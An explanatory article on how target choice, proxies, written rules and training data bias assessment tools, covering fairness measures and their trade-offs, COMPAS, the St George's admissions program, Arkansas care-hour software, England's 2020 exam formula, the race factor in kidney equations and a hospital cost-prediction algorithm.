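# How Design Choices and Training Data Bias AI Tools That Assess People, and How Audits and Records Can Reveal It

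## What an assessment tool does and what counts as bias in it

An assessment tool is software whose score or recommendation about a person is used in a decision about them. Employers use these tools to sort job applications, exam boards to mark essays, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, benefit offices to choose which claims to check, and courts to help decide whether a defendant can go home before trial. Some tools add up points by rules written by a programmer. Others use a statistical model fitted to thousands of past cases, and some now pass a person's documents to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Bias ordinarily means a leaning for or against someone, but in an assessment tool the word covers several different faults. A tool can have one of these faults without the others, so two people who have studied the same tool carefully may disagree about whether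 it is biased.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a company pays a developer to build a tool that helps it choose customer-support staff. The company wants to know whether each applicant would do the job well. That quality is the *construct*, and nobody can observe it directly, even in a person who already has the job. So the developer uses something the company records instead, such as the supervisor's rating after a year, the number of calls handled per hour, or whether the person stayed for 12 months. The recorded quantity that the model will predict is the *target*. The choice of target matters because a tool that predicts ratings will favour different people from one that predicts staying, even if the company describes both as measuring suitability.

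The developer then gathers *training data*, the past cases from which the model will learn, and decides which years and offices they should cover and how to handle people the company turned down, for whom no rating exists. Each past employee becomes a row of *features*, the inputs the model uses, such as years of experience, qualifications and gaps between jobs. Building these rows involves smaller but far more numerous choices. A two-year gap can be entered as a number, as a yes or no, or not at all, and someone has to decide what to enter when an applicant left a box blank. The developer also picks a type of model and a measure of error, and a fitting procedure sets the model's weights so that its predictions come as close as possible to the recorded targets.

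When the application later arrives, the software turns it into the same features, and the model turns those into a *score*, say 64 out of 100. The software compares the score with a *cut-off*, the point at which the recommendation changes. The company has set the cut-off at 70, perhaps only because its recruiters have time for 50 interviews a week, so the tool recommends rejection. The *decision* formally belongs to a recruiter, who may read all, a few or none of the applications below the cut-off. The developer also chose whether the recruiter's screen displays a number, a red label or a ranked list.

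Bias can enter anywhere along this route. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) divides it into three types by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, as when past supervisors marked down staff with foreign accents. Technical bias comes from the system's limits, such as a form with no way to record a qualification from abroad. Emergent bias appears only once the system is in use, for example when the company opens an office whose applicants differ from the ones the developer had in mind. Friedman and Nissenbaum count discrimination as bias only if it is both systematic and unfair, which excludes random errors and consistent errors that wrong nobody.

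### Unequal results, unequal errors, unequal meaning

Finding bias in a finished tool calls for something to measure, and there are three main candidates.

The simplest is a difference in results. If the tool recommends 30 of every 100 men and 18 of every 100 women, the selection rates are 30% and 18%, and the usual summary is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

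The ratio here is 0.6, below four-fifths, the level under which US employment guidelines begin to treat a gap as evidence of adverse impact. An auditor can compute the ratio without knowing how anyone would have performed in the job, which makes it convenient but also limits what it shows. A lottery would have a ratio of about 1 without assessing anyone, and a low ratio does not establish that the tool misjudged any applicant.

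Unequal errors are a different matter, and to find them one must know what actually happened to people. Write Y = 1 if a person has the outcome that the model predicts and Y = 0 if not, and call a person flagged if the score is above the cut-off. Then, for each group separately:

false positive rate (FPR) = people flagged with Y = 0 ÷ all people with Y = 0

false negative rate (FNR) = people not flagged with Y = 1 ÷ all people with Y = 1

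Which of these errors harms the person being assessed depends on how the tool is used. A false positive in a bail tool may keep someone in jail who would have stayed out of trouble. In the hiring tool, a false positive gives someone a job, while a false negative denies a job to someone who would have succeeded in it. Concern about unfair assessment predates this software. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) recounts that the psychologist Robert Guion wrote in 1966 that an employer discriminates unfairly when people with equal probabilities of success on the job have unequal probabilities of getting it. Guion also saw that this definition is difficult to apply, because an employer can observe success after hiring someone but never the probability of it beforehand.

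Lastly, a score may measure the construct differently in different groups, so that a 64 from one applicant stands for better work than a 64 from another. The standard check is calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. For groups A and B and every score s:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | score = s, group B)

Calibration, however, compares the score with the target, not the construct. If supervisors underrate one group, a model can reproduce their ratings accurately, pass the check, and still understate how well that group works. Test designers have tried to get closer to the construct by examining individual questions. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote a 1979 definition that calls a question unbiased if people of the same ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, regardless of group. But the best available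 measure of ability is often the total score on the same test, so this comparison can miss a fault that affects all the questions.

### Cleary's test

Most of these ideas come from American educational testing in the years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964, when critics asked whether entrance tests discriminated against Black students. T. Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, was the first to put the question in mathematical form. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) defines a test as biased against or in favour of a group if its predictions are consistently wrong for that group.

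The procedure is short. Take the admission-test scores of all students at a college, together with the grades they later earned, and fit a single straight line:

predicted grade = a + b × test score

Analysts subtract each student's predicted grade from the actual one and average these differences within each group. If the average is near zero in both groups at every score level, one line fits both groups and the test passes. If Black students with a given score earn better grades than the line predicts, the test underpredicts for them, and a college that admits by the common line will turn away Black students who would have done as well as the white students it admits. This check is essentially calibration for an outcome measured on a scale instead of as a yes or no.

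Cleary applied the test to the SAT, the main US college admission test, at three integrated colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Under Cleary's definition, this is bias in the students' favour. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that the SAT may instead be biased against Black students, and the grades even more so. The regression cannot distinguish between these explanations. Robert Thorndike raised the general objection in the 1970s that the method assumes the later grade is a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure of what the college cares about.

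Another awkward property of Cleary's criterion is that the worse a test predicts grades, the wider the gap between the groups' scores must be for the test to count as unbiased. Richard Darlington showed this in 1971 by restating the criterion in terms of correlations. Under simplifying assumptions about the distributions, a test passes only if its correlation with group membership equals the correlation of grades with group membership divided by the correlation of the test with grades. Suppose grades correlate 0.2 with group membership. A good test that correlates 0.8 with grades must then correlate 0.25 with group membership to pass, while a mediocre test that correlates 0.5 with grades must correlate 0.4 with group membership.

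### Why the measures conflict

Even a careful developer cannot always equalise everything across groups at once. In a small example that shows why, a score is either high or low. In both groups, 60% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers have the outcome, so the score is perfectly calibrated. But the base rate, which is the share of all members who have the outcome, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

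These figures fix how many people score high. If h is the share of high scorers in group A, then 0.6h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.5, which gives h = 80%. The same sum for group B gives 20%. With 1,000 people in each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score, has the outcome | 480 | 120 |
| High score, does not | 320 | 80 |
| Low score, has the outcome | 20 | 80 |
| Low score, does not | 180 | 720 |
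| False positive rate | 320 ÷ 500 = 64% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |
| False negative rate | 20 ÷ 500 = 4% | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% |

If a high score is a warning, members of group A who will never have the outcome are more than six times as likely to get one as their counterparts in group B. If a high score wins a job, group B's impact ratio is 20 ÷ 80, or 0.25, and the tool turns away 40% of group B's capable applicants but only 4% of group A's. These disparities can arise without a prejudiced programmer or a faulty record, even though the score means the same thing in both groups.

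Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. They asked for three things: that a score of, say, 0.6 mean a 60% chance of the outcome in each group; that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups; and that people who do not have it also receive the same average score in both groups. The core of the reasoning fits in a few lines. Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its members who have the outcome and y the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or

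(1 − p) × y = p × (1 − x)

If x and y are the same in both groups while p differs, the equation can hold for both only when y = 0 and x = 1, that is, when the score identifies everyone correctly. So a score can meet all three conditions only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Equal base rates do not guarantee that it will, and one way to meet the conditions in that case is to give everybody the same score, which is useless. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal. The theorem also applies to scores that human judges assign.

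Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reached a parallel result for tools with a cut-off. It concerns the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the outcome, and follows from one identity:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV, below 100%, but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match. A developer can still equalize one of the error rates. In the example above, the tool could flag only 125 of group A's 800 high scorers, picked at random. That lowers group A's false positive rate to 10% and keeps its PPV at 60%, but raises its false negative rate from 4% to 85%. The developer could instead set a separate cut-off for each group and give up equal PPVs, which Chouldechova thinks is preferable in some cases.

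Little of this was new to psychometricians. Darlington had already proved that Cleary's criterion conflicts with Thorndike's rival criterion, with the same two exceptions: when the test predicts perfectly or when the outcome is unrelated to group membership. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that research on the subject largely stopped after 1976, without agreement on which criterion to prefer.

### The COMPAS dispute

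The question arose again in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Reporters at the American news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people whom Broward County, Florida, had assessed before trial in 2013 and 2014, and matched them to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counted a score of 5 or more as higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45%) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23%) as higher risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk, which is the false negative rate for each group.

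Northpointe answered that the tool was equally predictive for both races. Among defendants it rated higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. A judge at a bail hearing knows the score but not the outcome, so the judge needs to know how reliable a given score is, and that differed little by race. The company argued that the unequal error rates were to be expected from an unbiased rule when two groups have different distributions of scores.

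ProPublica accepted the arithmetic but kept its conclusion, arguing from the defendant's position instead of the judge's. People who will not reoffend have an interest in not being mistaken for people who will, and in Broward County that mistake was made about twice as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. The reporters added that COMPAS put 59% of Black defendants in the higher-risk category, while 51% were arrested again. For white defendants, the figures were 35% and 39%. Thorndike had proposed the same comparison, between the share of people flagged and the share who have the outcome, as a test of fairness in 1971. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and biased from the defendant's.

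The two error measures are easy to confuse, and ProPublica did so in this reply when it wrote that 45% of Black *higher-risk* defendants were misclassified. In fact, 45% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again had been rated higher risk. Of the Black defendants rated higher risk, 37% were not arrested again, compared with 41% of white defendants with the same rating.

Some of the technical objections to ProPublica's analysis do little to weaken its findings on error rates. Northpointe complained that ProPublica had drawn the line too low by grouping medium scores with high ones, but when the reporters counted only scores of 8 and above, the ratio between the false positive rates grew from two to three. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found a processing error that had raised the two-year rearrest rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error makes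 the 63% and 59% too high but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica's strongest-sounding reply is weaker than it sounds. In *Technical Response to Northpointe*, the reporters say they allowed for base rates with a regression, in which Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score than white defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later record of arrest. But a false positive rate also compares people with the same later outcome, and a calibrated score can produce a gap in that comparison. In the two-value example, the score is calibrated by construction, yet members of group A score higher than members of group B with the same outcome.

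The remaining explanation is the difference in reoffending rates, which were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants in the data. Chouldechova showed that, with these base rates, near-equal predictive values made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable, but that imbalance can still do harm. If a higher-risk rating adds a fixed penalty, then among defendants who do not reoffend, Black defendants receive a larger penalty on average than white defendants. The difference is the fixed penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates, or about two and a half months per person for a 12-month penalty. If the rating instead leads to help, such as a treatment programme, the same gap would have a different effect, so the choice between Northpointe's measure and ProPublica's depends on what a court does with the score.

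Both sides also used new arrests to measure new crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have done so. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from the other, the base rates, error rates and calibration are all wrong by an amount that nobody can calculate from the arrest records.

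## Rules and weights written by the programmer

A bias that a person writes into a tool as a rule should be easy to find, unlike the distortion in arrest records, because anyone with access to the formula can read it. Four well-documented tools show how such rules get in and how long they can last. One selected applicants for interviews at a medical school, one allotted home care to disabled people, one set exam grades, and one estimated patients' kidney function.

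### Screening applicants at St George's

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places. It interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and rejected the rest on their written applications. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to do this first screening, to save his colleagues time and remove inconsistencies between them. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, describes how Franglen studied the way staff graded applicants, wrote rules to match, and adjusted them until, by 1979, the program's results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

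The program counted applicants as good if the panel would have graded them highly. The panel had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, so the program did too. The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth as a *proxy*, which is recorded information that stands in for information that is missing. As a result, women and minority applicants were less likely to get an interview than their academic records warranted. According to the editorial, the school may have refused interviews to as many as 60 of its 2,000 applicants a year purely because of their sex or race.

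Joe Collier, a lecturer at the school, found this out partly by luck. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls seeing a handwritten number on the forms of students who came for interview, and writing four letters to the dean about how the school selected them. In November 1986 he passed an open office where a junior administrator, William Evans, was entering applications, and noticed questions on the screen about gender and ethnicity. He asked Evans to enter the applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. The same application entered as female and non-Caucasian scored 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version would have earned an interview and the second a rejection. Evans said that race counted much more than sex.

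Before the school adopted the program, a senior committee had reviewed it and seen nothing wrong. When Evans raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep them confidential. Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the Race Relations Act. The Commission found the school guilty of discrimination. The school accepted the finding, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1988), and offered places to three applicants it had turned down.

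The editorial defended Franglen's program as people still defend such tools, saying that it added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The 90–95% correlation does not prove this. Suppose that one applicant in ten had a non-European name, that these applicants were as well qualified as the rest, and that the panel marked each of them down by half a standard deviation, enough to move an average applicant from the 50th percentile to about the 31st. A program that copied the panel except for this penalty would still correlate 0.99 with the panel's gradings, and so would one that doubled the penalty. The correlation depends mostly on the other 90% of applicants and on everything else in the grade, so Franglen could have reached 95% with a harsher penalty than the panel's or with none. When Collier confronted him, Franglen replied "It used to be worse", which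 suggests that the penalty had changed over time.

The editorial also pointed out that 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. These figures are little evidence of how either school treated its applicants, because nobody had recorded how many minority students applied. Even if the program had copied the panel's decisions perfectly, it would have reproduced unlawful discrimination. Franglen's own views hardly matter here, although researchers have since tested experimentally whether programmers' prejudices enter their models.

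### Home care in Arkansas

The Arkansas tool did not reproduce earlier decisions. The state's ARChoices programme uses Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, to pay for aides who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Until January 2016, a nurse visited each person and decided how many hours of help to allow. After that, the nurse still asked more than 280 questions, but software used the answers to sort the person into one of 23 "Resource Utilization Groups", each with a fixed number of hours.

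Assigning hours by group assumes that the 23 groups capture every difference that affects how much help someone needs. A nurse who saw a need that the grouping missed could no longer add an hour for it. The state's Department of Human Services chose the number of hours for each group. *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented recipients in court, reports that the department admitted losing the data on which it had based those numbers.

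A department review in May 2016 found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. The department released no figures on the size of the losses or on who had gained. In a state lawsuit, recipients with profound physical disabilities alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. About 100 people went to Legal Aid within a year, most of whom had been getting at least 40 hours a week and had lost between 20% and 60% of them. Legal Aid inferred that the most severely disabled people had lost the most. People who seek a lawyer are likely to have lost more than average, but the hours allowed and awarded also support Legal Aid's inference. The two older programmes had allowed up to 48 and 56 hours a week. The new system allowed up to 81, but by September 2016 nobody had qualified for that many, and in November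 only 158 people were in the group that received 46.

The lawsuits also exposed a mistake in applying the grouping rules, separate from any bad assumption in the rules themselves. A contractor had turned the rules into software, and in a federal trial in 2016 the software and the founder of the grouping system produced different results for the same client, so at least one of them had misapplied the rules. Hardly anyone was in a position to notice a coding error like this, because recipients saw only their hours and nurses only entered the answers. The algorithm was 16 pages long, and the official in charge of the programme and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand it and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

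Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016) reports that a federal judge ruled in November 2016 that the department had given recipients inadequate notice of the change. In May 2018 a state judge barred the department from using the method until it had properly adopted a rule, again because of inadequate notice. The department's account, *Court Ordered Information*, gives the same reason for the 2018 ruling. Because both rulings were about notice, the courts did not have to decide whether the groups measured need correctly.

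### England's exam grades in 2020

After the COVID-19 pandemic stopped that summer's exams, schools in England sent in a proposed grade for every student in every subject, together with a ranking of the students. Ofqual, the exam regulator, expected the proposed grades to be generous, because earlier research had found that teachers tend to overpredict. For most classes it therefore kept the teachers' ranking and replaced their grades with the output of a formula:

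P = c + r × (q − p)

The calculation runs once for each grade. P is the share of this year's class who will get that grade or better, and c is the share of the school's students who did so in recent years. The other terms adjust for a class that is stronger or weaker than those in the past. Ofqual used the national relationship between students' earlier exam results and their later grades to predict the share for the school's past students (p) and for the present class (q). The weight r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were available, using the lower of the proportions for the past and present groups.

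Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* works through an example for A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. At one school, 42.7% of past students got a B or better, against a prediction of 38.3%. The prediction for the present class is 43.7%, and r is 0.89:

P = 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3) = 47.5%

In a class of 35, the top 17 in the teachers' ranking therefore get a B or better, before a final adjustment that keeps national results in line. Because 4 of the school's 89 earlier students failed, the formula gives this class a pass rate of 96.9%, which means one failure. The student ranked 35th therefore fails, even if the teachers proposed a pass, because the calculation doesn't use their proposed grade.

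Ofqual assumed that a school's students would do as well as their predecessors, after adjusting for differences in the two groups' earlier exam results. This assumption works against strong students at schools with weak results, and against schools that have recently improved. Ofqual had announced that it intended to use schools' past results. Correspondence from before the grades came out, published by the education newspaper Schools Week (2021), includes a warning that students would be judged on those results and "not on individual merit". Of the A-level grades issued on 13 August 2020, 39.1% were lower than teachers had proposed and 2.2% were higher, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

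Small classes got different treatment, because a handful of past results is a poor basis for a prediction. Ofqual measured size with an average of the number of students now and in the past years used for the prediction:

size = 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ students now + 0.5 ÷ past students)

Below a size of 5, the teachers' grades stood. Above 15, the formula alone decided how many students got each grade. In between, Ofqual blended the two. For example, a class of 8 with 24 past students had a size of 12, so its grades depended 30% on the teachers and 70% on the formula. Ofqual foresaw that generous grades would survive in small classes. It decided not to offset them by lowering grades in larger classes, which would have disadvantaged those students.

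This rule doesn't depend on the type of school, but class sizes differ between types. In fee-paying independent schools, 8.3% of A-level entries were in classes small enough to keep the teachers' grades, compared with 0.6% in sixth-form colleges, which are large state colleges for students over 16. The share of entries at grade A or above rose from 43.3% to 48.7% in independent schools and from 21.9% to 22.0% in sixth-form colleges. Ofqual attributed such differences mainly to small classes. The fully exempt classes explain only part of the independent schools' gain, since without them the share would still have been about 47.7%. Blended classes may explain some of the rest. In the 2019 data, they held about three times as many A-level entries as the exempt ones.

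Ofqual had tested the formula for fairness on earlier years' data and found that the make-up of a school's intake had very little effect on the formula's accuracy. A later analysis found no evidence of systematic bias against students with protected characteristics or from disadvantaged backgrounds. These findings do not refute the complaint about strong students in weak schools, because a formula can be right on average for every ethnic group and income level while it underrates the best student in a class and overrates another. The two errors cancel out in the average. Four days after the results, Ofqual announced that each student would receive the higher of the two grades.

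### A multiplier for race in kidney medicine

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. Measuring it directly is slow and expensive, so laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that comes mainly from muscle and builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. An equation from 1976 did this without using race. In 1999, researchers developing a new equation found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood than white participants with the same measured GFR, so they multiplied the estimate by 1.21 for Black patients. To support this adjustment, they cited studies that reported greater muscle mass in Black people. In *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) object that those studies used unrepresentative samples and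 lacked validated measures of muscle. Study staff had also assigned participants' race by skin colour.

The equation that replaced it in 2009 kept a smaller factor. NIDDK's *Previous eGFR Equations for Reference*, from the US government's kidney research institute, gives the formula, which for a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dL reduces to:

estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

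A 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.4 has an estimated kidney function of 18.5 if his record does not list him as Black and 21.5 if it does. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis starts to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant only when this estimate is 20 or lower, so this man would start only if his record did not list him as Black.

The 1.159 came from a regression, in which Black participants' measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. But people chose to include race in the regression as a yes-or-no variable, and then to apply the average difference to every Black patient. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, checked the result against direct measurements in 311 Black patients with kidney disease.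 In patients whose true GFR was between 40 and 45, the equation was almost exactly right with the factor and 5.9 too low without it. Between 20 and 25, just above the transplant threshold, it was 5.1 too high with the factor and only 1.3 too high without it, so the factor did the most harm where it could affect transplant decisions. In the wider group of 1,616 patients, the median time to reach the threshold was 13.9 years with the factor and 12.0 years without it.

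In 2020 the two main US kidney organisations set up a task force on the question, and in 2021 it recommended an equation that researchers had refitted without race. The National Kidney Foundation's *CKD-EPI Creatinine Equation (2021)* gives both men in the example the same estimate, 19.8. The change made estimates less accurate. According to the review *CYSTATIN C*, the new equation tends to underestimate GFR slightly in Black people and overestimate it slightly in everyone else.

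Changing the equation does not restore the waiting time that patients have already lost. The network that runs US organ allocation banned race-based estimates of kidney function from July 2022, and from January 2023 it required transplant centres to check old test results and restore the lost time. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, counted 6,103 corrections in the first six months, which restored a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 16.4. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* summarises a later study that found more than 21,000 corrections and linked the policy to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The corrections depended on old laboratory records, however, and at the hospital studied in *A Single-Center Assessment of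 the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, 104 of 274 eligible patients did not have the ones they needed.

### One program in place of many judges

Of these four tools, only the one at St George's was meant to copy human decisions. Copying them would have changed which applicants were rejected, even if the average penalty had stayed the same. Suppose half of a panel takes ten points off for a foreign name and the other half takes off nothing. A program fitted to their average takes five points off everyone with such a name. An applicant who would clear the cut-off by three points without the penalty used to have an even chance, depending on who read the form, and now always fails. An applicant who would clear it by eight points used to have the same even chance and now always passes, so the total number of rejections may not change.

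An error in the Arkansas software could also affect anyone in a programme that served about 8,800 people, whereas a nurse who misjudges need affects only the people she visits.

There are still good reasons to use a single rule. Two nurses may give the same person different hours of care, and the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette* reported that federal officials told Arkansas they "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". In England, returning to teachers' judgement did not close the gap between types of school. At grade A or above, independent schools led sixth-form colleges by 21 percentage points in 2019, by 27 under the formula and by 29 in the final grades. Part of the rise from 27 to 29 points probably occurred because more independent-school students were already close to an A, but the formula was clearly not the only source of the gap.

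The strongest argument for an explicit rule is that people can test it and sometimes undo it. Collier could test the program by changing two entries on a screen, but the panel's members would have noticed if he had asked them to grade the same applicant twice. Transplant centres could recalculate thousands of old estimates, but nobody can work out what a particular admissions tutor would have done in 1975 with a different name on the form.

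Written rules can reveal bias only if someone examines them in time. The committee at St George's approved the program, the race factor was in print for more than 20 years, and Ofqual published its full formula only on the day students got their grades. The Commission for Racial Equality concluded that everyone involved in selection has a responsibility to find out what the program contains, an early form of the duty to keep a written record of it. A formula alone also doesn't show why its numbers were chosen. Critics could challenge the race factor because its developers had cited their evidence on muscle mass. Arkansas had lost the data behind its care hours, so nobody could check why one group of disabled people was supposed to need 46 hours a week and another group fewer.

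## Choosing what the tool predicts

When a model learns its weights from past cases, the developer chooses which recorded quantity it will predict. That choice can bias the tool even if the model predicts the quantity perfectly, and there is no written rule about race or disability to find.

### How an accurate prediction can be biased

Let N be the construct, such as a patient's need for care, and T the target, such as the patient's medical costs next year. The target is a biased stand-in for the construct if people with the same need have different average costs depending on their group:

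average T given N = n, group A ≠ average T given N = n, group B

In the simplest case, cost is proportional to need, at a rate k that differs between the groups:

T = k × N

Suppose a unit of need costs 1,000 in group A and 700 in group B, because members of group B get less care for the same illness. A tool that predicts cost perfectly gives each person a score equal to their need multiplied by their group's cost per unit. If a care programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of 8,400 or more, members of group A qualify at a need of 8.4 (8,400 ÷ 1,000), but members of group B qualify only at a need of 12 (8,400 ÷ 700). A person in group B with a need of 10 has a predicted cost of 7,000 and is not admitted, while a healthier person in group A with a need of 9 is admitted.

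This score is calibrated, since people with the same score later have the same costs. More data would not make it fairer, but a less accurate model could be fairer. Suppose a model is given everyone's need but nothing that distinguishes the groups, and that the groups are equally numerous at every level of need. Its best prediction of cost is 850 per unit of need, so the cut-off of 8,400 admits both groups at a need of about 9.9. This model's score fails the calibration check, because at the cut-off members of group A cost about 9,900 and members of group B about 6,900. If a developer fixed that by giving the model each person's group, the cut-off would again admit group A at a need of 8.4 and group B only at 12.

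### Predicting cost to find the sick

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found this structure in commercial software that US hospitals use to choose patients for care management, a programme that gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The software predicts a patient's total medical costs for the coming year from a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for enrolment if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those who scored above the 55th.

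The researchers had the scores, later costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

Black and white patients with the same score had nearly the same costs, however. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. The software was well calibrated for cost, its target, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less was spent on specialists and surgery for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance,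 so the researchers considered other possible causes, such as transport, time off work, trust in doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients.

An impact ratio would have made the software appear to favor Black patients, when it was biased against them. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the software selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions compared with 1.2 for white patients, and a tool that treated equally sick patients the same way would have selected them even more often.

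To estimate how much more often, the researchers replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This measures the gap more than it forecasts what a better tool could achieve, because the swaps relied on patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which no developer could have known. The swaps also brought in sicker Black patients from below the cut-off but not sicker white ones.

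In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models on different targets. They built all three in the same way, again without race, using two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. One model predicted total costs, another avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of active chronic conditions. For each model, the table shows the share of each outcome that occurred among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, and the share of those patients who were Black.

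| Target of the model | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well, and a developer could have defended any of the targets. But the Black share of the selected group was nearly twice as high with the last target as with the first.

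### The reply that the aim was to control cost

UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the software as Impact Pro, replied that the researchers had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do" (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, 2019). The reply has some merit, because the patients in the study were covered by contracts that make hospitals bear part of the financial risk of their care. A hospital that wants to forecast its bills should predict cost, and the score was close to unbiased for that purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call the choice reasonable, and note that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used tools of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

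But a programme meant to save money needs patients whose costs it can reduce, and they are not always the patients with the highest costs. Avoidable cost is the more relevant target because care management saves money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that lead to emergency room visits, while it increases some other spending, such as primary care. The model trained on avoidable costs captured 21.5% of them, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total costs, and it selected about 50% more Black patients. Total cost was therefore the weaker choice even for a hospital that cared only about money. Such a hospital might still choose to predict avoidable costs rather than chronic conditions, which would make the selected group 21.0% Black instead of 26.7%. The choice between those two targets depends on what the programme is for, so better data would not settle it.

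The company's other defence was that hospitals should consider many things besides the score, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes an industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, who asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital had used it. The hospital's enrolment records partly answer her question, because they show that doctors had the chance to correct the bias but corrected very little of it. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

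### What has happened since

In October 2019, two New York regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it. By then, the manufacturer had repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it kept the same inputs and training process but tried a new target that combined health and cost. This cut the excess to 7,758, a fall of 84%. Both sides hoped to include the experimental change in a later version of the product.

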